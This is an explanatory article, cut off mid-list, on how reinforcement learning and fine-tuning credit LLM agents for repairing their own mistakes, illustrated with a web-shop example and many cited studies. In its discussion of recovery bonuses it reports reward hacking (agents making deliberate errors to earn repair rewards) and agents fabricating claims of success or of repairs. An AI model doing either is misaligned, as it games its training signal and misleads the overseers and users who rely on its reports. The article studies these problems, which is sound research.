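# Credit for recovery, backtracking and undo actions in the training of AI agents

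## What does it mean to credit an agent for repairing its own mistake?

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by acting on software, such as a web browser, a command line, or a set of functions that look up or change records. After each action, the software returns an observation, such as a screenshot or an error message, and the model picks its next action based on what has happened so far. The full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is the trajectory. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

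Developers train many of these agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Often the only reward is an outcome reward, which depends solely on whether the task was complete at the end. A step reward instead applies to a single action, and may come from a process reward model, a second model that scores the individual steps of a trajectory.

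Agents often make mistakes and then correct them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs of coding agents and found that 71% of the successful ones had recovered from at least one error. The figure is probably lower for agents that research questions online, because only 36.9% of the successful trajectories in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) contained an error, and some of those reached the right answer by luck. Recovery here means noticing an error and acting to correct it. The repair is the action within the recovery that restores what the error damaged. A repair that returns the environment to an earlier state, such as going back a page or reverting an edit, is an undo action. It is hard to decide whether a training reward should credit a repair, because without the mistake there would have been nothing to repair.

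### Value, advantage and credit

Credit assignment means deciding how much each action in a trajectory contributed to its result. An outcome reward provides almost no information about this. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, that agents now act over ten to a hundred turns or more, and that if reward comes only at the end, one wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

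To do better, one needs a measure of how well things stand in the middle of a task. The usual measure is the value of a state, the expected final reward $R$ if the current policy carries on from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$$

If success pays 1 and failure 0, the value is simply the chance of success. One can estimate it by brute force: put the agent in the state a hundred times, let it continue, and count how often it finishes the job. The same expectation for a state together with a particular action is written $Q(s,a)$, and *AgentPRM* (2025), a proposal for process reward models suited to agents, trains its scoring model to predict this quantity. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

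$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average in that state. The value of a state depends on the policy, so a careful agent and a careless one can have very different chances of success from the same web page. Training changes these values as it changes the policy.

### The wrong order

Suppose an agent must change the delivery address on one order in a web shop. It opens the list of orders, opens the wrong order, goes back, opens the right one and saves the new address. This is a realistic task. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests for tool-using agents, includes a similar request and checks that the agent looks the order up.

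| Action | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.60 | |
| Open the order list | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Open the wrong order | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Go back to the list | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Open the right order | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Save the new address | 1.00 | +0.20 |

These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with one another. Two of them are plain assumptions. With the right order open, the agent succeeds four times in five; otherwise it mistypes the address, say, or stops before saving. And the start stands at 0.60 because one attempt in seven never reaches the list and fails. The other two values follow from how the agent behaves. From the list it opens the right order three times in four. On the wrong order it notices half the time and goes back; otherwise it carries on, and succeeds with a chance of only 0.1. So

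$$V(\text{list}) = 0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.70$$

$$V(\text{wrong order}) = 0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.40$$

Each equation uses the result of the other, since an agent that goes back to the list may open the wrong order again. This is the only solution to the two equations. If the shop always responds to each action in the same way, the changes in the right-hand column are also the advantages of the five actions. Opening the wrong order has an advantage of −0.30, and going back has an advantage of +0.30.

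Agents of the recent past noticed their mistakes about half the time. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put desktop agents into states where a mistake had already happened and checked whether they recognised it straight away. GPT 5.1 did so in 33.9% of cases, OpenCUA-32B in 50.3% and Qwen3-VL-Plus in 65.4%. Noticing late is worse than noticing early. OpenCUA-32B completed 37.2% of the tasks when it took over one step after the error, but only 25.9% when it took over five steps after.

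Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted recoveries in runs without planted errors. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, usually within two or three steps. They completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, compared with 20.6% of runs where they repaired none. Some of that gap must come from hard tasks, which make both repair and success less likely, so it overstates what a repair is worth. On tasks where all three of the models compared made errors, the repair rate rose from 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 64.4% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

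The example depends heavily on the noticing rate. If that rate rises from one half to one and everything else stays the same, the list and the wrong order both come out at 0.80. An agent that always notices its mistake loses only two steps by opening the wrong order.

The example is unrealistic in one respect, which is that its agent has no memory. After returning to the list, it is as likely to open the wrong order as it was the first time. A real agent still has the earlier steps in its context and should do better. Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in repairs. Once an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Memory may not explain all of this difference, since errors that are easy to repair once are presumably easy to repair twice. If the agent in the shop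 never opened the same wrong order twice, it would stand at 0.80 after going back, higher than before the detour, because it would have learned which order to avoid.

### Errors and repairs of different kinds

So opening the wrong order may not have been a mistake. If the list shows only dates and prices, and the customer has described the order as "the one with the lamp", opening a likely order is a sensible way to find out what it contains. It is a mistake if the list shows order numbers and the customer gave one. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) treats a first reasonable attempt that fails as exploration if the failure is informative, and further attempts down the same ruled-out path as noise. This distinction is hard to apply. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 agent steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, then asked language models to do the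 same. The two models they analysed closely did worst on the neutral steps, the category that includes exploration. A grader that mistakes exploration for an error will also mistake returning to the list for a repair, and credit the agent for correcting something that was never wrong.

An agent sometimes recovers from a failure it did not cause, as when the shop's server is down and the agent waits and tries again. Such cases are a minority, at least in coding. Zhao and colleagues traced 9.4% of the errors that decided failed runs to the environment or to causes outside their main categories, and the rest to the agent's handling of information or its lack of skill. The distinction matters for rewards because an agent can't normally cause a server failure to earn a reward for recovering from it, but it can open a wrong order whenever it likes. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues,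 2026) describes a training method that records whether each error was self-induced, external or of unknown origin, and treats the repair accordingly.

An agent can claim to have fixed a problem without fixing it, so a reward that relied on such claims would train agents to report repairs whether or not they made them. In one of Diao and colleagues' cases, a message fails to send because the phone's cellular service is off. The untrained model switches the service on and reports the message as delivered, without sending it again. The trained model switches the service on, resends the message, and receives a new message identifier, which is evidence from the environment that the repair worked. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated claims of success in 26% of failed runs, and most of the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer be recovered. Duan and colleagues count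 a recovery only when the recorded observations show that the error or its effect is gone.

Retries need more care than they usually get. Repeating a failed action unchanged looks like the opposite of recovery, and labelling schemes for agent steps tend to mark it down, but sometimes it is exactly right. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort failed tool calls by what the agent should do next:

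- The failure is temporary, as when a server returns the code 503 ("service unavailable"). The agent should make the same call again.
- The call itself is faulty, for instance because a required field is empty. The agent should change the call.
- The agent lacks permission, and the server returns 403. No retry will help, and the agent should stop and tell the user.
- The message is ambiguous, such as a missing file, and the right move depends on the context.

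Agents sometimes repeat a failed call when they should change it, and sometimes don't repeat it when they should. After a temporary failure, five of the six models in Woo and colleagues' first experiment made the same call again in at most 37% of cases. It is therefore wrong to credit every retry, or to credit only retries that change the call.

All of this assumes that repair is possible. Going back from an order page leaves no trace. If the agent saves the new address on the wrong order, it can restore the old one only if it kept a copy and the parcel has not left. Once the parcel has left, the best available action is to tell the customer. Fan and colleagues point out that someone working on a mathematics problem can usually backtrack from a bad line, but an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file. Retries can also do damage. Woo and colleagues warn that if an agent repeats a timed-out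 payment without checking whether it went through, the customer may be charged twice. Diao and colleagues give reversible damage half the weight of irreversible damage, and a later repair does not remove the penalty for the original error.

### The dilemma

In the clearest case that these distinctions leave, the agent made the error itself and was not exploring when it did, the damage was reversible, and the environment confirms the repair. Should the agent get credit for going back?

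Suppose going back earns no credit beyond the outcome reward. It still raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.70, but the policy learns this only from a single number at the end of the attempt, which also covers every other step. Agents trained this way may therefore press on in a bad state. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 82% of failed runs continued well past the last point at which recovery still looked possible, with agents repairing the wrong thing, repeating a failed approach, or running checks that could no longer change the result. Visible signs of error were about as common in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%), but agents responded to at least one of them in time in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The study does not prove that the reward is to blame, since it compared finished models without varying how they were trained, and it judged in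 hindsight when a run was past recovery. It does show that agents miss many chances to recover, which a better reward might encourage them to take.

The obvious remedy is a recovery bonus, an extra reward for each repair. If the bonus is 0.10 each time the agent returns from a wrong order, an agent that goes straight to the right order and finishes the task earns 1.00. An agent that opens the wrong order first, goes back and finishes earns 1.10, and one that makes the same detour three times earns 1.30. The customer gets the same result in each case. Diao and colleagues warn that a policy may gain reward by creating a mistake and then fixing it. The result would be a deliberate error, meaning a mistake that training has made more likely because correcting it earns reward. The term doesn't imply conscious intent. Reinforcement learning makes whatever tends to come before reward more likely,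 and here the wrong order comes before the bonus.

The agent in the example, as it stands, would lose more than it gained from this. Opening the wrong order lowers its expected success by 0.30, and half the time it would fail to notice and miss the bonus as well. But the bonus also trains the agent to notice, and the more reliably it notices, the less opening the wrong order lowers its expected success. Once it always goes back, the mistake only adds two steps, so a bonus of any size makes the mistake worthwhile unless extra steps are penalized.

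## What does a reward for the final result alone teach about mistakes and repairs?

An outcome reward already teaches agents to repair their mistakes to some extent. If it did so fully, a recovery bonus would be unnecessary. How well it works depends on how the training algorithm turns one number at the end of an attempt into a change in the probability of each action.

### Group-relative policy optimization

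Many developers train agents with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that appeared in 2024 with the model DeepSeekMath. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network to estimate the value of each state. GRPO drops that network, which saves a lot of memory, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, and compares several attempts at the same task instead. One round of training goes like this:

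1. The current policy attempts the same task several times, often 8 or 16.
2. The grader gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. Every token in attempt $i$ gets this same advantage $A_i$. Tokens are the fragments of text that the model writes one after another. The observations returned by the software don't count, because the model didn't write them.
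5. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

Suppose four attempts at the address change earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.5) gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. In one successful attempt, the agent opened the wrong order, went back and finished the task. It also opened the wrong order and went back in one of the failed attempts, but then mistyped the address. Every action gets the advantage of its whole attempt, so the wrong click in the successful attempt gets +1, and the repair in the failed attempt gets −1, the same as the typing mistake that caused the failure.

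If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard deviation shrinks when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger. With one success in eight attempts, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. A rare success on a hard task may well contain several errors, which also get +2.65.

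### What happens on average

A common explanation for agents' bad habits is that errors collect credit in successful attempts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, reply that flawed actions also occur in failed attempts, often more frequently, so the total push on them should be negative. The web-shop example bears this out. Its average success is 0.60, so over many attempts each action earns its chance of success afterwards minus 0.60. (Dividing by the standard deviation roughly doubles these figures and changes nothing else.)

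| Action | Chance of success afterwards | Average credit from the outcome reward | Advantage in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right order | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Open the wrong order | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Go back to the list | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Press on in the wrong order | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.30 |

The outcome reward discourages the wrong click and favours the repair, without any step labels. The last two columns differ because GRPO compares each action with the average for the whole task instead of the average for the state the agent was in. This doesn't change what the agent learns on average. The probabilities of the actions available in a state sum to one, so only the differences between the actions' scores matter, and going back scores 0.60 higher than pressing on in both columns. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which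 trains models to use image tools with an outcome reward alone, defines the value of a tool call in the same way, as the chance of a correct answer with the call minus the chance without it.

A repair can therefore become more likely even when its average credit is negative. If the agent had only a 0.50 chance of success after going back, the repair's credit would average −0.10, but the credit for pressing on would still average −0.50.

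A reward for the final result alone is a noisy signal about individual actions, because four wrong clicks in ten end in success and get rewarded, and three returns to the list in ten end in failure and get penalized. The noise hardly matters in a task this short. A common rule of thumb is that a difference should be twice its standard error, and by that rule about four examples each of going back and pressing on would show which is better. But if the address change is one of ten jobs in the same task, the agent has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each of the other nine, and the reward requires all ten, the gap in success rate between going back and pressing on falls from 0.60 to 0.08. The agent then needs about 60 examples of each. The problem is much worse for agents that act over a hundred turns than for the one in the shop.

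### Errors that survive training

Liu and colleagues also give a formula for the average push against a flawed action. If the policy chooses the action with probability $q$, and the action adds $r$ to the risk of failure, the expected advantage it collects is

$$-q\,r\,(1-q)$$

For the wrong click, $q$ is 0.25 and $r$ is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The factor $r(1-q)$ is the same 0.30 as before, and multiplying by $q$ accounts for how often the click happens. The push is strongest when the agent makes the mistake half the time. Above that rate it weakens, because an agent that nearly always opens the wrong order makes few other attempts to compare against. The push also weakens as $r$ falls, and it is zero when the agent succeeds as often after the mistake as without it.

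Liu and colleagues found that some flawed actions became more entrenched when they trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text. Repeated actions were more common in failed attempts, so training should have made them rarer, but the model came to give some of them a higher probability. They attribute this to interference between similar situations. Successive turns of a task differ by a single observation, and there are few actions to choose from, so an update that makes an action more likely where it is right also makes it more likely where it is wrong. They confirmed that one training step on one example shifts the probabilities in others, most of all for the same action. If a mistake is already common, this effect may outweigh the weak training signal against it. They therefore recommend starting reinforcement learning from a model that seldom makes such mistakes,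 and training it to classify actions as good or bad alongside the task.

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that errors also persisted in models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of tool calls with errors in correctly answered attempts fell at first and then levelled off, at around 15% for one model and 10% for another. The paper attributes this to the positive reward that these errors receive, which leads the model to treat them as acceptable. The formula suggests a simpler explanation that predicts much the same curve. A bug that the model fixes on the next turn barely lowers its chance of a correct answer, so training puts little pressure on the model to avoid it.

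### When retries collect the blame

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a failure of this kind of training. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, learned to solve mathematics problems with Python under a multi-turn version of GRPO. Its accuracy rose to 39.0% at step 200, then fell to 26.6% by step 500, well below the 35% of a model trained without tools. The average share of tool calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4% over the first 200 steps to 48.4% over the rest.

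The study adds up the credit that lands on tool calls. The version of GRPO it examines counts each attempt's reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation. For a group with both successes and failures, the total credit per token is then

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar{m}^{+} - \bar{m}^{-}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $N$ is the number of tokens and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The terms in the bracket are the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in successful attempts and in failed ones. Everything outside the bracket is positive, so the total is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, on average, than successful ones.

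The total credit for tool calls can be negative even when most attempts succeed. Suppose three attempts each succeed in two turns with one tool call, and a fourth fails after four turns and three calls, with all calls equally long. Each call in a successful attempt gets +0.82 and each call in the failed one gets −1.22, for a total of about −1.2. In the actual training run, the total was negative in 80.8% of batches.

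This figure depends heavily on the length of failed attempts. The study's training objective averages over all tokens, so a long attempt influences the update more than a short one. With equal weight for every attempt, only 8.2% of the same batches had a negative total. In 73.6% of batches, length weighting turned a positive total into a negative one. Equal weighting is not necessarily better, though. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most training libraries average over tokens and describes this as fairer, especially for long answers. Under equal weighting, a bad step in a failed attempt of 5,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as the same step in a failed attempt of 500.

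Retries make failed attempts longer. When its first tool call failed, the model called a tool again on the next turn 89.4% of the time, compared with 11.9% when the first call succeeded. The median attempt continued for another 2,048 tokens after a failure and 107 after a success. In all four models tested, retries were more common in attempts that ended with a wrong answer. Every retry in such an attempt gets the same negative advantage as the failed call, even one that fixes the error.

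A negative total does not by itself make tool calls less likely, because a retry still becomes more likely if the alternatives in the same state do worse. As its accuracy fell, the model used tools more often, in 72.1% of attempts after step 200 compared with 67.8% before, but it wrote worse calls. The most likely cause is therefore the interference that Liu and colleagues describe, in which penalties for hopeless attempts also make sound calls elsewhere less likely. The study doesn't test this directly.

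Its remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), makes three changes:

- If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, TACA raises them all by the same amount until the average is zero.
- It compares the rewards of attempts that used a tool with those of attempts at the same task that did not, and adjusts the credit for the decision to call a tool accordingly.
- It stores tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them.

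Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the smaller model's success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing any one of the changes lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by about three points. A version of GRPO that drops the division by length and by standard deviation gained only 0.4 points. These are good results for small models, but they come from a single training seed.

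TACA protects tool use in general and doesn't distinguish repairs from errors, so a failed call and the retry that fixes it get the same upward adjustment. The stored calls come from tool-using turns in successful attempts, and these apparently include calls that failed and needed correcting.

### The case for leaving errors uncharged

The discussion so far has treated credit for an error as a defect, but *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, suggests that it may be useful. The team trains without a value network, partly for efficiency. In their example, a model partway through a solution can take a step that leads directly to the answer or one that contains an error from which it could still recover. A perfect value function would rate the faulty step lower, and standard credit assignment would penalize it. The team considers this penalty a mistake,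 because the model can learn trial and error from the faulty step as long as it recovers and reaches the right answer. They care more about the model learning good strategies for new problems than about high accuracy on the training problems.

The argument holds for a single successful attempt but not on average. Kimi Team and colleagues' own update rule subtracts the mean reward of the sampled answers, so a step that lowers the chance of success gets negative credit on average, as the wrong click does in the shop. The outcome reward puts the wrong order 0.40 behind the right one on average, as a perfect value function would, so giving up the value function makes the penalty noisier but doesn't remove it.

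A perfect value function would penalize detours that leave the current policy less likely to succeed than its usual choice would, but not useful exploration, such as opening a likely order to look for the lamp, because that doesn't lower the expected success.

The argument is partly right, because a state's value doesn't account for what the policy might learn there. An agent that stops opening wrong orders also stops practising how to back out of them, a skill it may need in a harder task where it can't avoid mistakes. Noisy credit prolongs this practice because errors disappear more slowly. But the practice is haphazard, and a developer who wants an agent to practise repairs could instead place it in states where something has already gone wrong. The argument also applies better to reasoning than to action, where some errors can't be undone.

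### Cutting corrected errors out of the record

*CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) removed the errors from successful attempts before training small models that use Python, and accuracy went up. This suggests that the errors were not valuable practice.

When code fails during an attempt, one method shows the model the error message and lets it retry up to three times. If a retry works, the method returns to the point of failure and rewrites the record. If the corrected code closely resembles the original, the method keeps the original reasoning and swaps in the new code. If the two differ a lot, it treats the reasoning as faulty and replaces the whole turn. The policy then trains on an attempt in which the code appears to have worked the first time. Because the model wrote the correction after seeing the error message, the method also recalculates how probable the corrected code would have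 been without that message.

For a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 72.7% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 59.4% to 67.1% on the 2025 problems. A small part of this gain came from the rewriting staying on during the test. With it switched off, the model scored 72.1% and 64.6%, still more than five points above the comparison run on both sets, because it had learned to make fewer errors in the first place.

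This work may also offer some support for Kimi Team and colleagues' view. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues rewrote only 70% of the attempts and left the rest unchanged, to preserve the model's ability to debug its own code. The accuracy scores don't show how well either model recovers when a call fails. The method also relies on failed code having no lasting effects. If the agent in the shop had saved an address to the wrong order, deleting that step from the record would leave the changed order unexplained.

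Xu and colleagues also used the deleted errors to train the model to prefer each corrected call to the failed one. This made it slightly better at repairing code snippets but didn't improve its overall success, and training eventually collapsed. They suspect that most failed calls came from faulty reasoning earlier in the turn, so that penalizing only the call punished the wrong part. Any scheme that assigns blame step by step could have the same problem, since the step where an error appears may not be the step that caused it.

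Other methods leave the record intact and change what the policy learns from it. Shang and colleagues generate more attempts than they need, then favour the successes with the fewest tool errors and sample the failures at random. Tool errors kept falling after the point where they had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, but the surplus attempts took extra computing time. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) train agents to analyse satellite data. When a successful attempt has a positive advantage, they give zero credit to the turns that contain errors. Their reward also includes penalties, so a successful attempt can score below its group's average. In that case, the turns that repaired something get zero instead of blame. The rule removes undeserved credit and blame without adding a bonus for repairs, so it gives an agent no reason to make mistakes on purpose. It doesn't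 help with repairs in attempts that fail.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach to CLEANER by turning the policy's own failed tool calls into exercises in correction. It attaches an error message to each failed call. For a badly formatted call, the message states which rule the call broke. For a well-formed call with the wrong content, a second model, trained on about 2,000 examples, writes a plausible error message. The method uses the most recent failures first, so that the policy practises on mistakes it still makes.

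## Does imitating corrected mistakes teach correction or teach mistakes?

A developer can show the model examples of repairs instead of waiting for rewards to favour them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on recorded trajectories, often from a stronger model, and learns to predict each token the agent wrote from everything before it. If a record shows an agent opening the wrong order, going back and opening the right one, the model learns to go back from a wrong order. It also learns to open the wrong order in the first place, because it is trained to imitate every action in the record.

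### Copied errors and loss masking

How serious this is depends on the records. A common method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, has a model attempt many tasks, discards the failures and trains on the successes. Suppose an agent does this with its own attempts. If it copies the successful ones perfectly, its new probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

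In the web shop, the chance of opening the wrong order from the list falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.14. The chance of going back from the wrong order rises from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.70 / 0.40 = 0.88. Copying successes therefore teaches the agent to make fewer mistakes and to repair them more often, as the outcome reward does on average.

The danger of teaching mistakes is greater when developers construct the records, which they do because agents produce too few repairs by themselves. If the agent in every record opens the wrong order and then goes back, a model that copies the records perfectly will do the same every time.

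Loss masking is the usual safeguard. The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is a token in the record, $\pi$ is the probability the model gives it, and $m_t$ is 1 or 0. A token with $m_t = 0$ adds nothing to the loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce it, but the token stays in the context the model uses to predict later tokens. Developers already mask observations this way. If they also mask the wrong click, the model learns to go back from a wrong order without learning to open one. Xu and colleagues' method of cutting errors out of the record can't do this, because it removes the repairs along with the errors.

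Masking the error prevents training on the record from reinforcing it, but any tendency the model already had to open the wrong order stays roughly the same.

### Training on errors from the start

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether models copy the corrected mistakes in their training data. They trained language models from scratch on program-generated, school-style word problems, which gave them full control over the errors. Each problem states how some quantities depend on others, and the solution works them out one at a time. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

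The program inserted mistakes of this kind with a fixed probability at the start of each sentence in a solution. It began to define a quantity that the solver could not compute yet, then added a special token meaning "go back". It could insert several false starts in a row before continuing correctly. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data trained on fewer problems.

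| Error rate in the training data | Average accuracy, errors not masked | Average accuracy, errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

The gains were largest on problems longer than any in the training data. On one such set, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% at an error rate of 0.5. Masking made almost no difference to accuracy.

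The models made few of the mistakes they had trained on. With an error rate of 0.2 in the training data and no masking, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. At 0.5, they went back two to four times per problem, even though the training data averaged one false start for every correct sentence. Masking reduced this number. Ye and colleagues attribute the low number of mistakes to how the models generate text. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. Even if half the training examples contain a mistake at that step, each correct continuation appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that outputs the most likely continuation will be correct.

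This protection has limits. A model that samples in proportion to its probabilities, as it must to produce varied attempts for GRPO, should make more of the mistakes it has copied. The argument also assumes that errors are spread over many options. If a customer has only two orders, there is only one wrong order to open, so at an error rate of 0.5 the wrong click is as likely as the right one.

The quality of the errors matters too. Ye and colleagues tried an easier way to create them, which takes a quantity from later in the solution and presents it as a false start, even if the solver could already have computed it. This raised average accuracy to 95.5% at an error rate of 0.1 but lowered it to 74.6% at 0.5, and masking didn't help. The models probably learned to retract good steps. Masking the supposed error wouldn't prevent that, because the models would learn it from the retraction.

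### Adding correction later

The gains mostly disappeared when Ye and colleagues lightly fine-tuned a model that had trained only on error-free solutions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small number of additional ones. At an error rate of 0.2, average accuracy was between 85.2% and 92.9% after fine-tuning, depending on the settings, compared with 91.8% before. Masking did matter here, since accuracy with the fewest trainable weights fell to 85.2% without a mask but only to 90.5% with one. Updating all the weights raised accuracy to 96.9%, but took as many additional tokens as the original training.

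Error detection was much easier to add than error correction. A very small adjustment to the model trained on error-free data gave a detector that was 99% accurate. But when the model rewrote each sentence that the detector flagged, accuracy on one hard set of problems rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with 95% for a model trained on errors from the start. Ye and colleagues conjecture that a model must revise the internal computation behind a mistake to correct it, which takes larger changes to its weights.

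They therefore advised putting corrected errors into pretraining rather than relying on fine-tuning. That advice may be too strong for today's models. Their own models had no corrections in their training data before fine-tuning, whereas the data for a model trained on a large part of the internet probably includes many.

### Masking in coding agents

Fine-tuning with masks has since worked for agents that repair software. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs by a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the harmful steps without being told which runs had succeeded. They tested the trained model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports.

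| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| All runs, no mask | 28.5% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in both kinds | 29.4% |

Adding the failed runs without a mask made the model worse, but masking their harmful steps made it 1.3 points better than training on successes alone. This advantage is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points, and repeated training runs on identical data differed by up to 1.4 points.

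The last row is surprising, since the critic had flagged only 4.1% of the steps in successful runs. One possible cause is the critic. On hand-labelled steps, it caught 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. It was instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct path, so in a successful run it may have flagged exploration that the agent needed. Alternatively, the agent may have already repaired many of the flagged errors, and copying a repaired error may do little harm.

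A mask on whole steps also can't separate a faulty line from the correct code around it. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a plain account of the same work, describes an agent that writes a script to reproduce a bug, gets one line wrong and fixes it two steps later. The researchers did not label the first step a mistake, because the rest of the script was correct. With that step unmasked, a model would also learn to write the faulty line.

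*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a critic by masking steps that produce an error when they run, such as a failed tool call or a failing test. Masking these steps and putting easier tasks first in training together added 3.8 points for a 32-billion-parameter model, on records that came mostly from successful runs. The rule is easy to apply but crude, because it masks useful steps, such as running a failing test to reproduce a bug, and can miss severe mistakes that produce no error message.

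None of these studies of coding agents counts mistakes directly, so we can only infer a lower error rate from a higher success rate. Still, training on corrected mistakes need not make a model more error-prone. Unmasked errors did little harm in Ye and colleagues' pretraining, where they were scattered and genuine, but they lowered accuracy in light fine-tuning and in training on failed coding runs. Masking the errors recovered at least part of the lost accuracy in both cases.

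### Injected errors and the model's own

A model may learn to correct the errors in its training data and still fail to correct the ones it makes itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the worked solutions and followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They masked the wrong steps.

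Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and let the models continue. Some of the errors came from the program that had produced the training data, and others came from a counterpart of each model trained only on correct solutions.

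- On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of its twin's.
- On multiplication, the Gemma model recognized 83% of the injected errors and 20% of its twin's.
- Qwen did best on multiplication, where recognition fell from 100% to 78%. But correction fell from 99% to 40%, and in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it simply repeated the original error.

Qwen was also one of the two models that improved at Sudoku. Since it recognized so few natural errors there, most of that improvement probably came from something other than self-correction.

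The injected errors were realistic. For multiplication, the program could reproduce at least 95% of the twins' errors exactly, given 10,000 tries at each. Wu and colleagues conclude that covering the right kinds of error is not enough, because a model's own errors depend on the context. Injected errors fall at random steps, which the model can usually do correctly, whereas a model that makes an error of its own is likely to repeat it when it retries the calculation. The 2024 paper on SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method for self-correction, had reported a similar mismatch.

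These results are easier to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' than the two papers' titles suggest. Ye and colleagues also had little success with light fine-tuning. Mistakes in their task were easier to correct, because a model that had started on the wrong quantity only needed to choose another one, whereas a model that has added two numbers wrongly must redo the same sum and get a different answer.

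### Agents that train on their own errors

If the mismatch is the problem, the errors in the training data should come from the agent itself. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, build records this way for three text environments: an online store, a set of science tasks and a crafting game. The method works as follows:

1. The agent explores each task with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several actions at each point and looks further into the promising ones. This produces good and bad attempts that share a beginning.
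2. The agent reads one of its bad attempts and picks out the first action it judges to be wrong. The method cuts the attempt off there.
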